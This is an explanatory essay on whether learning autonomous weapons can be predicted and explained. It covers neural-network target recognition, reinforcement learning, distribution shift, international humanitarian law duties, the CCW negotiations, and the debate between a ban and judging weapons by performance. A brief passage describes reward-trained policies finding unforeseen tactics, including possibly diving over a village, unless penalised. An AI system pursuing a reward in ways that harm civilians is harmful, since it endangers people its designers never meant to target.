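# Predictability and explainability of adaptive autonomous weapon systems

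## Learning weapons, and what it means to predict or explain them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles. A growing number of weapons now find targets, steer or coordinate with one another using programs that engineers trained on data or in simulation instead of writing line by line. Such a program can be very accurate even though its users have a poor idea of when it will go wrong or why it fired. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about whether armies may use autonomous weapons and on what terms. Much of that argument concerns whether the weapons are "predictable" and "explainable", words that different speakers use to mean different things.

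### What makes a weapon autonomous

Any autonomous machine runs a loop in which sensors take in the surroundings, control software works out a response, and the machine acts. In an autonomous weapon, the loop includes the choice of what to attack. Once the user switches the weapon on, anything that matches a stored target profile, such as a radar signature or the shape and heat of a type of vehicle, triggers a strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

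None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC lists several weapons that already work this way, including ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles, systems that protect tanks from projectiles, some loitering munitions (drone-like missiles that wait over an area for a target) and ordinary mines. The definition excludes drones that fly themselves while a person picks each target, and software that only recommends targets to a commander.

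In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets by themselves, according to ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), and such weapons generally ran on simple rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI-based lethal autonomous weapons as already deployed worldwide, but activists interviewed by the Associated Press for ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described select instances in conflict zones and no widespread rollout.

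Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all hold roughly the view set out above, which they call the standard one. Others require much more of a system before they call it autonomous. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The Geneva negotiators' draft, the *Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), follows the standard view, though a 2026 wording added a reference to loss of life.

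The standard view distinguishes autonomy from intelligence. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best course of action. A landmine, for example, has complete latitude over whom it kills but no intelligence.

### What makes a weapon adaptive

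The control software inside the loop can come about in different ways, and the differences matter more for prediction than the word "autonomous" does.

Engineers can write a weapon's rules by hand. For example, they might instruct an anti-radar weapon to home in on any transmitter that operates within a certain frequency band and pulses at a certain rate. A reviewer can read that instruction, argue about it and check how it handles borderline cases.

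Engineers can instead train the software on examples and then freeze it. Training adjusts a long list of numbers that determine the software's behaviour, but these numbers stop changing before the weapon leaves the factory. Every copy contains the same numbers, so soldiers get the same software that testers examined. Armies may still retrain the software between missions and send out a new frozen version, which raises the question of how much testing each update needs.

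With online learning, the software keeps changing during use, so the version that fires may be one that nobody has tested. Lundgren and Wood think such systems "almost certainly" could not go through the testing and verification that armed forces require before fielding a weapon. They therefore object to making online learning part of the definition of autonomy, because the definition would then settle the debate without argument. The ICRC also sees a heightened danger in machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun.

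An adaptive weapon is an autonomous weapon whose behaviour was learned, whether or not it keeps learning in the field. The term is a little misleading for frozen software, which has stopped adapting. But frozen software is harder to judge, because it can score well in tests even though its makers may be unable to explain how it reaches its outputs.

### How the learning works

Most target recognisers are neural networks. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point. The network processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category, say 0.91 for "tank" and 0.09 for "truck".

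At the start the weights are random and the scores are nonsense. Training needs pictures that people have already labelled. For each one, the program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer: if the picture shows a tank, a score of 0.91 costs about 0.09 and a score of 0.07 costs about 2.66. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program nudges each weight that way:

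w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. After many such adjustments over many pictures, the scores are right most of the time.

The network is not given a definition of a turret, and no single weight represents one. Schraagen (2024) mentions calculations with tens of millions of parameters and concludes that people can no longer understand such networks. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) describe a trained model as a device that outputs the most likely prediction given its training data. They write that it can match or beat people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to a person. One source of such errors is a fixed set of categories. A network with only the categories "tank" and "truck" has to divide its score between them even when the camera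 is pointing at a school bus.

Labels are of little use for teaching a machine how to search an area or dodge a missile, because there is no list of right answers. For this engineers use reinforcement learning. The program being trained is a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each possible action. It acts in a simulator and collects rewards that the designers have fixed: perhaps plus 100 for reaching the target, minus 100 for being shot down and minus 1 for every second that passes. Training makes the actions that led to a high total more likely next time. The total usually discounts later rewards,

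G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ a little below 1, so that the policy prefers success soon to success later.

The designers choose the rewards and the simulator, and the policy's behaviour follows from them. If flying low along a line of trees helps the simulated drone survive, the policy will learn to do so, even if nobody thought of it. Training will not discourage diving over a village unless the reward penalises it.

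### Predictable in what respect?

In its 2019 report, the ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a weapon works, from a broad one, knowing the outcome of using it. Its example is the anti-personnel mine, which is among the most predictable weapons in the narrow sense because it goes off whenever anything above a certain weight presses on it. But the person who lays the mine cannot know who will step on it or when, so it is also among the least predictable in the broad sense.

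Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes finer distinctions. Suppose a unit sends a loitering munition that recognises vehicles using machine learning over a valley for two hours.

- Technical predictability is how consistently the system performs its task as it did in testing. If the recogniser was right 97 times in 100 on the test range, is it right about as often over the valley?
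- Operational predictability is how well the users can anticipate what the system will do on this mission: where it will search first, which vehicle it will go for, whether it will come back without firing.
- Predictability of effects concerns the consequences, including harm to civilians. The munition may hit exactly the truck that the crew had in mind, and the truck may turn out to be full of fuel and parked beside a clinic.

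A weapon can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. The mine, for example, is technically predictable but fails the other tests. A munition can also behave just as its crew expected and still have effects that nobody foresaw.

None of these is a fixed property of the machine. Spazian and colleagues say that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it varies with the environment and with how well the people involved understand the system. The same munition's behavior is far easier to predict over open sea for ten minutes than over a town for six hours. Proposals for regulation often include limits on time, area and type of target because these limits make the weapon more predictable without changing its software.

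### Reliability is something else

Reliability is a measure of how seldom a system fails. It says nothing about whether anyone can see the failures coming.

Suppose two recognisers each sort 10,000 test pictures and each gets 100 wrong, so both have an error rate of 1%. Recogniser A's mistakes fall at random. Recogniser B labels all of the test set's 100 pictures of flatbed lorries in snow as rocket launchers and gets everything else right.

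If each system flies over 20 flatbed lorries driving through snow, A will probably identify all 20 correctly, with about an 18% chance of at least one mistake. B will get all 20 wrong. In July, B makes no mistakes, while A still makes one in every hundred identifications. A commander who knows that B fails in snow can ground it in winter and have an excellent recogniser for the rest of the year, but no such order would reduce A's errors. A commander who does not know this might rely on B's overall success rate of 99% and send it out in snow, where it would attack an entire civilian convoy.

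The 1% depends partly on which pictures the testers happened to collect. If they had collected none of lorries in snow, B would have scored 100%. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and those in which it is used. UNIDIR (2021) calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", meaning that users can be sure some will occur but cannot say which.

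### What counts as an explanation

Holland Michel distinguishes predicting what a system will do from understanding why it does it. Understanding also depends on who is trying to understand. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who trained a network may be useless to an operator with eight seconds to decide.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given the reasons for a system's output in terms they can use. People can read the reasons directly in hand-written rules, but they have to extract them from a large network. The research field known as explainable AI develops ways to do this, and Wood, in a 2024 article, presents it as a response to systems whose workings are opaque. An extracted explanation may also be wrong. For example, a display might highlight a vehicle's gun barrel when the mud around its tracks actually changed the score. Such an explanation is plausible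 but unfaithful, because a faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output.

Traceability, a more modest aim, means recording inputs, outputs and actions so that investigators can reconstruct an event, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder. A good log will show that the recogniser gave a bus a score of 0.93 for "tank" and that the weapon fired 1.2 seconds later, but not why the recogniser gave that score.

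Predictability and explainability can each exist without the other. Consider a network that classifies ships from one type of camera, at sea, in daylight, and that has been right at the same rate through years of trials in those conditions. Its users can predict it very well, even though nobody may be able to say which features of a hull it relies on. Conversely, an engineer can fully and accurately explain a drone that dodges left or right at random to avoid being hit, but still cannot say which way it will turn next. The mine, whose mechanism is fully understood, is another example of a weapon that can be explained but not fully predicted.

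### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
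- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to check their targets and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

All three duties depend on foresight. The ICRC insists that they bind human beings and cannot pass to a machine. It reasons that, because nobody intervenes after activation, the user must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. IHL also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether new weapons are legal, a process known as weapons review. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain is already unlawful, because using it amounts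 to attacking without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC infers this from general rules, since IHL does not explicitly mention any autonomous weapons other than mines.

The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, each on a specific kind of weapon, including one that bans blinding lasers. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses autonomous weapons and had ten days of meetings in 2026 to work on elements of a possible agreement.

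In November 2026 the members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

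### Three positions

Some organisations would ban weapons that people cannot predict or explain. The ICRC (2022) asks states to rule out autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article, favours a legal requirement of "explicability", which would prohibit some ways of building a weapon.

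Others would judge these weapons by how well they perform under existing law. In their view, if a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians at least as well as the alternatives do, it matters little whether anyone can describe its inner workings. JURIST reports that at the November conference, Russia contended that IHL already governs autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Both positions are compatible with the argument from performance, though neither commits a government to all of it.

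The remaining position allows use under human supervision and with conditions such as limits on targets, duration and area. It overlaps with the call for a ban, because the ICRC wants such conditions for every autonomous weapon it would not prohibit.

Some of what divides the camps is a matter of values, or of how to read the law. A good deal of it is factual or practical:

- How far does a learned system's behaviour in combat depart from its behaviour in tests?
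- If nobody can explain a weapon, can testing, operating limits and legal review make up for that?
- Can engineers get faithful explanations out of a neural network, and do operators who receive them make better decisions?
- What happens in a swarm, a group of machines that coordinate mostly by local rules and act as one body, when the group does something that is written in no single member's program?
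- Would states obey restrictions, and what would they give up by doing so?

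## The case for banning weapons whose effects cannot be predicted and explained

The ICRC first called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons in May 2021. At the same time, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the use of all others. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC still does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to weapons "designed or used" in such a way that their effects cannot be predicted and explained. It would cover both a weapon that nobody can understand in any setting and a well-understood weapon that a commander activates in a place where nobody knows what might trigger it.

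### From the commander's duty to the ban

The ICRC's argument, which it develops in its December 2025 paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, has four steps:

1. The law of war binds the person who launches the weapon.
2. To respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, that person must foresee what the attack will do.
3. Some learned weapons do not allow anyone to foresee this.
4. So nobody can use those weapons lawfully.

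The first step is hardly in dispute. The GGE itself has affirmed that human judgement is essential to lawful use.

The second step raises the question of when an attack begins. A soldier with a rifle judges the target and fires at almost the same moment, but a loitering munition may strike hours after someone activates it. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, since no person decides anything after that. It concedes that lawyers disagree on this point. As precedent, it cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

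If the ICRC is right about this, the commander has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, which is difficult under the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Under distinction, a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that use. Someone who activates a weapon against such lorries at noon cannot know which of them will be carrying families at three o'clock. Proportionality depends on which civilians are near the target at the time of the strike and on the military advantage of destroying it then. Precautions include calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The ICRC adds that if another feasible weapon would leave time to call off the attack, the law may oblige the commander to choose it.

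These problems arise with any autonomous weapon, including one that runs on hand-written rules. The ICRC would address them by limiting when and where armies use the weapon, and against which targets. Such limits work only if the commander knows what triggers it. Using it without that knowledge, the ICRC writes, is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC compares this knowledge to what crews must know about guided bombs. A crew has to know that smoke can defeat laser guidance or that the enemy can fake a satellite signal, but it doesn't need to understand the electronics.

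The ICRC uses "explained" to mean that users understand what the sensors measure, what the target profile includes, how darkness or deception affects performance, and what errors to expect. It does not ask for an explanation of every weight in a network, so a frozen network could meet this requirement if its makers can supply this information.

The ICRC is less clear about how many machine-learning weapons a ban would cover. It is particularly worried about weapons that learn during an attack, which suggests a narrow class. But the closing recommendations of its December paper describe weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to learning during an attack. A later advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026) singles out a third class, "non-deterministic AI". A ban on learning during an attack would have little effect on armies if Lundgren and Wood are right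 that such systems could hardly pass military testing anyway, but a ban on everything that incorporates machine learning would remove most modern target recognisers.

The ICRC supports a new treaty even if existing law already forbids these weapons, because states read the existing rules differently and a treaty would settle what they require. It also cites the example of landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and again in 1996. In 1997 most states concluded that restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines.

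### Reasons for an attack

Some lawyers argue that the law requires attackers to explain an attack as well as foresee its effects. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the legality of an attack often depends on the attacker's explanation. A commander has to be able to say why a building looked like a headquarters, just as a police officer has to give grounds for an arrest.

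Sullivan shows that states describe these duties in terms of human reasoning. Under a US naval handbook, combatants must make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Canada refers to an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will bring a military advantage, and Germany holds that this advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. A commander who does not know which facts the software used, or how it weighed them, has trouble meeting any of these standards. Secrecy and lack of technical training can keep people from understanding a system, but Sullivan is most concerned that neural networks process information so differently from people that even full access and expertise may not be enough to understand them.

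Much of Sullivan's argument fits software that recommends targets, such as the Israeli system Sullivan describes, better than it fits autonomous weapons. An officer who receives a recommendation has to verify it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon receives none and needs a reason to switch the weapon on. That reason could be that the weapon struck only tracked armour in 4,000 trials on the same kind of terrain, and that no civilian in the valley owns a tracked vehicle. The user doesn't need to understand the network's inner workings to give this reason. Sullivan's argument is much stronger where legality depends on judging the individual case, such as whether a particular civilian is fighting.

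*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) examines what the law requires at each stage of a weapon's life. Before an army adopts a weapon, the weapon's developers have to find its weaknesses and tell users about them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found that one of the main causes was too little attention to finding weaknesses during design, which left operators unaware of them.

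Kwik and van Engers ask for much less when the commander is about to attack. They think it unrealistic to expect anyone to analyse an algorithm while lives are at stake, so a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will behave in that situation is enough. Following an earlier author, they suggest that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably suffice. The demands rise again after an unlawful strike, when the state has to find the cause, correct every weapon that runs the same software, and discipline or prosecute those responsible. This is hard if nobody can interpret the software, and harder still if the weapon destroyed itself on impact.

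They conclude that IHL does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI, but that a state arguably cannot use a fully opaque system and still meet all its obligations. They regard opacity as a matter of degree, and for systems that are not fully opaque, they recommend building in interpretability from the start and accepting some loss of performance.

### Article 36 and "explicability"

The campaign group Article 36 would make explanation a legal duty. Its *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* takes the idea from civilian rules on automated data processing, which oblige organisations to give intelligible accounts to people harmed by the processing. Richard Moyes, the group's managing director, proposes a working test in the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). Before using a weapon, the user should be able to give a meaningful explanation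 of the external conditions that will trigger it.

Moyes compares this with European data protection law, which he reads as giving people a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them. The parallel is loose, because someone turned down by a bank's software learns the reasons for one decision after it is made, whereas a commander would have to describe in advance how a weapon will treat things it has not yet encountered. The commander would not have to reconstruct how the software arrived at any single output, and users would not have to be programmers. Moyes points out that the three speakers can use their online meeting platform without knowing how it works internally.

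The test sorts designs roughly as follows:

- **A target profile that changes after launch** fails. Moyes calls it "straightforwardly unacceptable", because the user cannot describe a profile that does not exist yet.
- **A frozen profile that software learned from pictures** may fail. If nobody can identify the features that set it off, the user can say only that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, without knowing what looks like a tank to the software.
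- **Missile defences** such as Iron Dome and Aegis pass. Their operators know what triggers them and control where and for how long they run.

Three years later, the group was more cautious about frozen profiles. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) recommends agreeing on the general rule first and using later evaluation, including weapons reviews, to decide whether a particular learned tank profile satisfies it. This is sensible for a treaty meant to outlast today's technology, but it postpones the most important decision, since most armies would want to use frozen networks.

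### Who answers for an act nobody foresaw

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance and investigators cannot find out why. It may be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible, a problem writers call the responsibility gap. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended or knew. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some courts require only that the accused knew of a risk and accepted it, but Kwik and van Engers think that even this standard cannot be met if the user has no idea what the weapon might do. Causation is also a problem, because in most legal systems it depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result.

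An American fraud case illustrates the difficulty of proving intent when a program chooses its own methods. A trader named Coscia used an algorithm to manipulate a market with false orders. The court could establish intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If the program had been told only to maximise profit and had found the tactic itself, a conviction would have been much harder to get. A weapon that learned its tactics from rewards in a simulator could put prosecutors in the same position, and its makers and users would be harder to punish the less they understood about it.

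The campaigners put accountability near the centre of their case, although the ICRC leaves it outside the scope of its December paper. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the coalition delivered to the GGE in March, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons, and that users' "functional understanding" is a key part of that control. Moyes adds that an army can always appoint somebody to "carry the can". If that person had no means of understanding the weapon, though, the army has blamed someone who is not morally responsible.

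The usual reply is that commanders are accountable for the decision to deploy. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* emphasises commanders' duty to "exercise appropriate care" in deploying such systems, a duty drawn from a non-binding declaration that the United States developed. Kwik and van Engers accept part of this reply. They would say that a user caused the result if the user knew that a certain enemy tactic could cause a fatal malfunction and deployed the weapon anyway. The same reasoning can be extended to a commander who has been warned that nobody knows what the weapon will hit. That commander is aware of a serious risk, so claiming not to have known what the weapon would do is closer to admitting fault than to offering a defence.

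This reply seems adequate for moral blame and military discipline. It is weaker for war crimes trials, because awareness of an unspecified danger falls well short of knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. It also doesn't cover a commander who had good reason to trust a well-tested weapon that then failed in a way nobody had imagined. However, the law already tolerates blameless accidents with ordinary bombs. Inquiries then turn to the manufacturer, and the state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. The gap in individual responsibility therefore supports a ban only if weapons with learned behaviour would cause many more such accidents, or would leave investigators unable to trace their causes.

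### The separate objection to targeting people

Campaigners usually pair the proposed ban on uncontrollable weapons with a ban on machines that target people. Human Rights Watch (2021) lists them as two prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots (2021) would first ban every system with a target profile that represents people, on grounds of human dignity, and then ban systems that nobody can effectively control.

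The dignity objection does not depend on prediction. If a gun fired at anyone who crossed a painted line and at nothing else, and its users knew who would cross and when, they could predict its effects perfectly and explain them easily. The group Article 36 would still prohibit such a weapon, because it considers harming people through machine processing dehumanising.

The ICRC shares the ethical concern and adds legal reasons, most of which concern how unpredictable people are. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier can gain protection from attack within seconds. If an army used large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise any of this, they might leave no survivors, and the law forbids conducting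 hostilities on that basis. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC regrets that the 2026 draft contains no ban on targeting people.

Better sensors might weaken the legal reasons for a ban, but not the objection based on dignity. Someone who sees nothing undignified in a machine attacking an empty tank may still object that nobody can predict what else it will attack.

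### How much foresight the law demands

The weakest part of the ICRC's argument is the second step. The law's rule on proportionality concerns only harm that "may be expected" and advantage that is "anticipated". Kwik and van Engers note that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and that commanders who act reasonably and in good faith do not break the law when a strike goes wrong. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, says information is often critical to meeting legal obligations, but also quotes Clausewitz on war as the realm of uncertainty.

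The law evidently accepts uncertainty about a weapon's effects if users know the probabilities and these are good enough for the surroundings. An artillery crew, for example, cannot say where the next shell will land, but it knows from trials how widely shells scatter and can keep that whole area away from a village. If the scatter is too wide for the place, the attack is unlawful. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as an indiscriminate weapon because it could not be aimed at specific targets in Zagreb, not because its workings were opaque.

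The ICRC is inconsistent about how reliably users must be able to predict a weapon's effects. It tells them to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. Taken literally, this would rule out every sensor-triggered weapon, including those the ICRC would permit, because each has some chance of error. Elsewhere it asks only that users predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which fits the law better. It also objects that predictions about complex swarms would have to rest on probability distributions, but predictions about howitzers rest on them too.

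A better argument for the ban is that the measured probabilities may not hold where the weapon is used. Wind and wear change a shell's scatter in ways that gunners can calculate. A learned recogniser's mistakes may cluster in some condition that no tester sampled, like the lorries in snow, and then the commander knows the error rate but not whether it applies that day. If so, the argument depends mostly on the third step, a factual claim that will be true of some learned weapons and false of others. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that unpredictability restricts how, when and where armies may use these weapons but does not justify a blanket judgement about them.

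Those who favour a ban can answer that reliance on probabilities is itself the danger. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as armies replace the qualitative judgements the law requires with probabilistic outputs. Supporters of a ban can also point to a stricter reading of the law. Kwik and van Engers cite authors who hold that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a "remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably.

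Nobody has attached a number to "remote" in that formula, and Kwik and van Engers urge states to consider what quantitative standard they would accept for opaque AI. If one launch in 1,000 goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw, the possibility looks remote to a crew that launches one munition, but an army that launches 20,000 should expect it about 20 times.

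## The case for judging weapons by performance under existing law

The law of war forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a military objective, and it requires care from people who plan and launch attacks. Both rules concern what a weapon does and what its user could reasonably foresee. The law doesn't require a soldier to know how a weapon's guidance works. People who favor judging autonomous weapons by performance conclude that a weapon with a good enough record is lawful, even if nobody can describe its inner workings.

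A commander needs to predict what a weapon will do if it meets a tank, a bus, or a tank parked beside a bus. Trials can supply that prediction without anyone interpreting the weights of the weapon's neural network, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. This does not settle how many trials would be enough.

Requiring weapons to be explainable can also increase civilian harm. Suppose an army tests two target recognisers in the conditions where it will use them. The explainable one wrongly attacks 3 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles it meets, and the opaque one attacks 1. A rule against opaque weapons would force the army to use the explainable one and hit three times as many civilian vehicles. The duty to take precautions arguably favours the opaque one, because it requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising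 civilian harm. Kwik and van Engers would accept some loss of performance in exchange for interpretability, but a proponent of the performance view would ask how many more civilians would be harmed as a result.

Defenders of this position agree with the ICRC that a fundamentally unpredictable weapon is unlawful. They disagree with those who think that, even when a weapon has a good test record, someone must also be able to say what its software responds to.

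### Wood's argument against requiring explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that the demand for explainable military AI is largely misplaced. He assumes that armies act in good faith, review their weapons and set them to hold fire when in doubt. He also leaves aside software that keeps learning in the field.

The case begins with weapons already in service, such as anti-radiation missiles and ship-mounted guns. Most of these contain no AI, so explainable AI does not apply to them. Their crews need to know when the weapon works and when it doesn't, and they can learn this through ordinary training without an engineer's knowledge of the system.

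Some newer systems are opaque, but Wood thinks this often does no harm. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. Their manoeuvres were almost certainly opaque, but in a dogfight between jets there is supposedly little chance of attacking the wrong target. This conclusion seems hasty, since the same article discusses the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard.

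Opaque weapons used near civilians are harder to defend. Holland Michel's UNIDIR study describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, however reliable it is, because they don't know what it will find. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. What matters is whether the operators can predict what the drone will do *if* it comes to, say, a collapsed passage.

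If opacity makes even these conditional predictions unreliable, explanations may not help. During an unsupervised mission, nobody is there to read them. In Wood's view, explanations prepared beforehand would not help much either, because the output depends on angle, light, temperature and many other factors. A full list of these factors would be too long to use, and a short one might omit the factor that mattered.

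If a person does supervise the weapon, explanations may still mislead them. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program produced heat maps showing the parts of a dog photograph that supported each possible label. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Richer explanations take longer to read, and supervisors in combat have little time. An army might also decide that general training is enough to operate a weapon that provides explanations, or treat explainability as a "check box" that makes the weapon permissible. On this account, the Vincennes disaster resulted from the crew's overconfidence in their combat system, its poor interface and bad communication between units, rather than from opacity.

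Wood grants that explanations help engineers. Designers who can find out why a network produced an output can train it faster and remove unwanted behaviour, and technicians can repair it sooner after a mistake.

This concession matters because an explanation that only engineers see can still limit how a weapon is used. If engineers find that the recogniser fails on lorries in snow because it relies on white backgrounds, they can tell commanders not to use it in winter, and no operator needs to see a heat map. Wood's argument therefore weakens the case for showing explanations to operators, but hardly affects the case for making manufacturers explain a weapon to the officials who approve it. It is also compatible with much of what Moyes proposes, because a user who can state the external conditions that trigger a weapon has roughly what Wood means by predictability.

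### Soldiers and dogs

Armies already rely on people whose minds they cannot inspect. Many Western forces practise mission command. As Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues describe it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), leaders state their intent and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to make local decisions. Hepworth and colleagues want the human role in robotic warfare to move from control to command too, although they think machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

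Wood prefers a comparison with dogs. A combat assault dog is highly trained and usually predictable, but nobody can know what it is thinking, and it sometimes disobeys. Its handler learns when this is likely. Wood can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in the family Labrador, Buddy. One means that he knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before anyone stops him, so he should go on the lead at once. Written instructions would not help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist might know more than Wood about dogs' motives but still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

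Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on the comparison to propose a role for the handler throughout a weapon's life. The future handler would join while the system is still in training, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick it into failing. In the field, the handler would decide whether to use it, could refuse if the risk to civilians were too high, and would be responsible for what it does. After the mission, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say over retraining.

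Trust of this kind does not depend on transparency. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use words about trust to say that someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. People trust one another in all four ways without being able to observe each other's thoughts. An opaque machine might count as capable and reliable after passing enough tests, and even as ethical, in a loose sense, if it never attacked when targets were unclear. Sincerity seems to be the only one of the four qualities it could not have.

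Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more cautious. They say that, other things being equal, commanders should not deploy an opaque system. But they also see judgement as a finite resource, depleted by fatigue and overload. They give the example of a commander who can manage the present threat but could not cope if the enemy opened another front. If simpler systems and colleagues cannot relieve her, she may hand over a task such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles to an opaque system, because exhaustion would lead her into worse mistakes. They add that commanders who understand a system only a little should restrict where and when it operates, and those without even a minimal understanding should not use it.

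They also acknowledge a fundamental difficulty for the performance view. When an opaque recogniser controls a weapon, its users may be unable to choose sensible limits because they don't know what mistakes it could make.

### How far the comparison holds

The obvious reply is that soldiers can be questioned and punished, and that they do not all fail in the same way at once.

Questioning people does not reliably reveal why they acted, because they misreport their own reasons, often sincerely. Engineers can also test a frozen network in ways that no court can test a soldier, such as replaying the same scene a thousand times with a bus in a slightly different place.

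But an officer can also question a recruit before the fighting starts, asking what counts as surrender and correcting a wrong answer. The officer can also guess much of how the recruit will act in situations they never discussed, because both are human. Dogs are less like us, but handlers can draw on thousands of years of human experience with them. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks, whose errors can look senseless.

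Wood expects handlers who work with one network for months to develop reliable "gut feelings" about it, but the support for this is mostly analogy with dogs, and with pilots and tank crews who sense that something is wrong with their machines. Updates make such feelings harder to develop, because developers may retrain a network within weeks, while a dog changes little from month to month. Wood and Rebera note that retraining can be too frequent for a full review of each version. It could also make the handler's experience out of date.

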